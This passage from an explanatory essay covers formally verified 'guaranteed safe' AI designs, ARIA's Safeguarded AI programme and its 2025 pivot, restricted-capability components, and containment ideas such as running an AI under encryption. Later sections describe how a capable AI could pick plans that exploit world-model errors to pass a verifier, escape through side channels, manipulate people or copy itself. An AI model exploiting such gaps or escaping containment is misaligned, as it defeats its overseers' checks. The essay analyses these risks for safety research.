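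Even a perfect proof applies only to a machine that matches its description. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the wires and transistors in a DNA synthesiser match its proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server can inspect even less. Supporters hope to solve this with cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, because attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical behaviour.

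### What became of ARIA's programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest test of these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields. One part of the programme, Technical Area 2, would develop a general method for building such systems. In June 2025 the programme was still seeking a single team to lead the machine learning work, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

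Five months later, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that ARIA would make its mathematical tools broader and more powerful instead of funding specialised AI systems to use them. General AI models had improved so quickly that ARIA no longer thought the specialised systems worth funding. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists Technical Area 2 as cancelled. Nora Ammann is the new programme director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and ARIA describes the programme's focus as tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity.

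ARIA's pivot moves the work towards the area where critics have the fewest objections, though ARIA says it still believes in the original vision. A program's code specifies almost everything the program will do, whereas we have no such description of a virus or a voter. Programmers have already built a fully verified operating-system core, seL4, but it took a great deal of skilled labour. If AI models can now write most of the proofs, verified software could become much cheaper, and a model that wrote bad proofs would only waste computing time.

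Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He thinks a company that built only verified tools would lose to one that built generally capable AI, which is also Christiano's worry about competition. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to reduce the problem by reusing specifications and verification methods, so that each new system takes less work to check than the last.

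### Components with restricted abilities

An older proposal from the discussions around MIRI would limit what the heuristics can do. Designers would build the main reasoning system from principles they understand, and use messy components such as neural networks only for narrow jobs, with significantly restricted capabilities. For example, a network might recognise objects in camera images while a planner that the designers understand decides what to do about them. The network could not pursue a plan of its own if it had no ability to make plans.

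This protects against misaligned goals but not against ordinary accidents. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag, the planner may drive into the pedestrian even though its reasoning is correct. To meet Kosoy's condition fully, the planner would have to allow for every mistake the network might make, as the shield allows for every possible outflow of water.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can do nothing except add proved facts to a library. It would learn from mathematics and computer science, so it would have no significant knowledge of the outside world and no practice in influencing people. Its proofs could help verify more powerful systems.

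This makes safety depend on the designers' knowledge of what a component cannot do. They can be fairly confident about a small image classifier, but less so about a large model trained on much of what people have written. Restricting a component also reduces performance, and ARIA's change of plan suggests that this loss is growing as general models improve. A developer who wants the best proofs may therefore have to get them from a general model that has also learned a great deal about people, computers and networks.

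### When a capable heuristic finds a gap in the model

All these designs are most reliable when the untrusted part is not very good at finding gaps in the safety argument. Suppose one plan in a million exploits an error in a world model, the verifier approves it, and the same error makes it look better than any plan that doesn't exploit the error. A system that considers 100 plans has about a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan and choosing it, while a system that considers ten million has a 99.995% chance.

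This affects the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ. Engineers might estimate ε by running a modest system for a year and counting how often the model was wrong. That estimate would no longer apply to a more capable system, which would visit different situations and whose search would select for those where the model errs in its favour. Evolutionary search found a gap of this kind when it produced the circuit that turned its own board into a radio, and it is a weak optimiser compared with the systems that safety researchers worry about. A runtime monitor helps only if the error becomes visible while the fallback can still work.

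A sufficiently capable program might also affect the world in ways other than through its approved outputs, because running it uses electricity, warms the hardware and relies on software that may have flaws. Kosoy has considered running the AI under a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without being able to read it. The AI could then influence the world only through its approved outputs, if the encryption is sound and the physical assumptions are right. She expects the encryption to slow the AI so much that it might not be able to compete with unaligned systems.

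*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* sets an upper limit on the capability of the AI systems to be contained. They may be able to manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers, but not to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Above that limit, even a model based on the best available physics could have gaps that the AI understands and its designers do not.

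A quantiliser has some protection against harms that nobody thought to specify, because its bound covers every kind of harm that the base policy rarely causes. It gets this protection by searching less hard, which also prevents it from doing much that a careful person would almost never do. A verified system can search as hard as its developers like, but its safety then depends on a model being correct even in situations that only the AI has examined.
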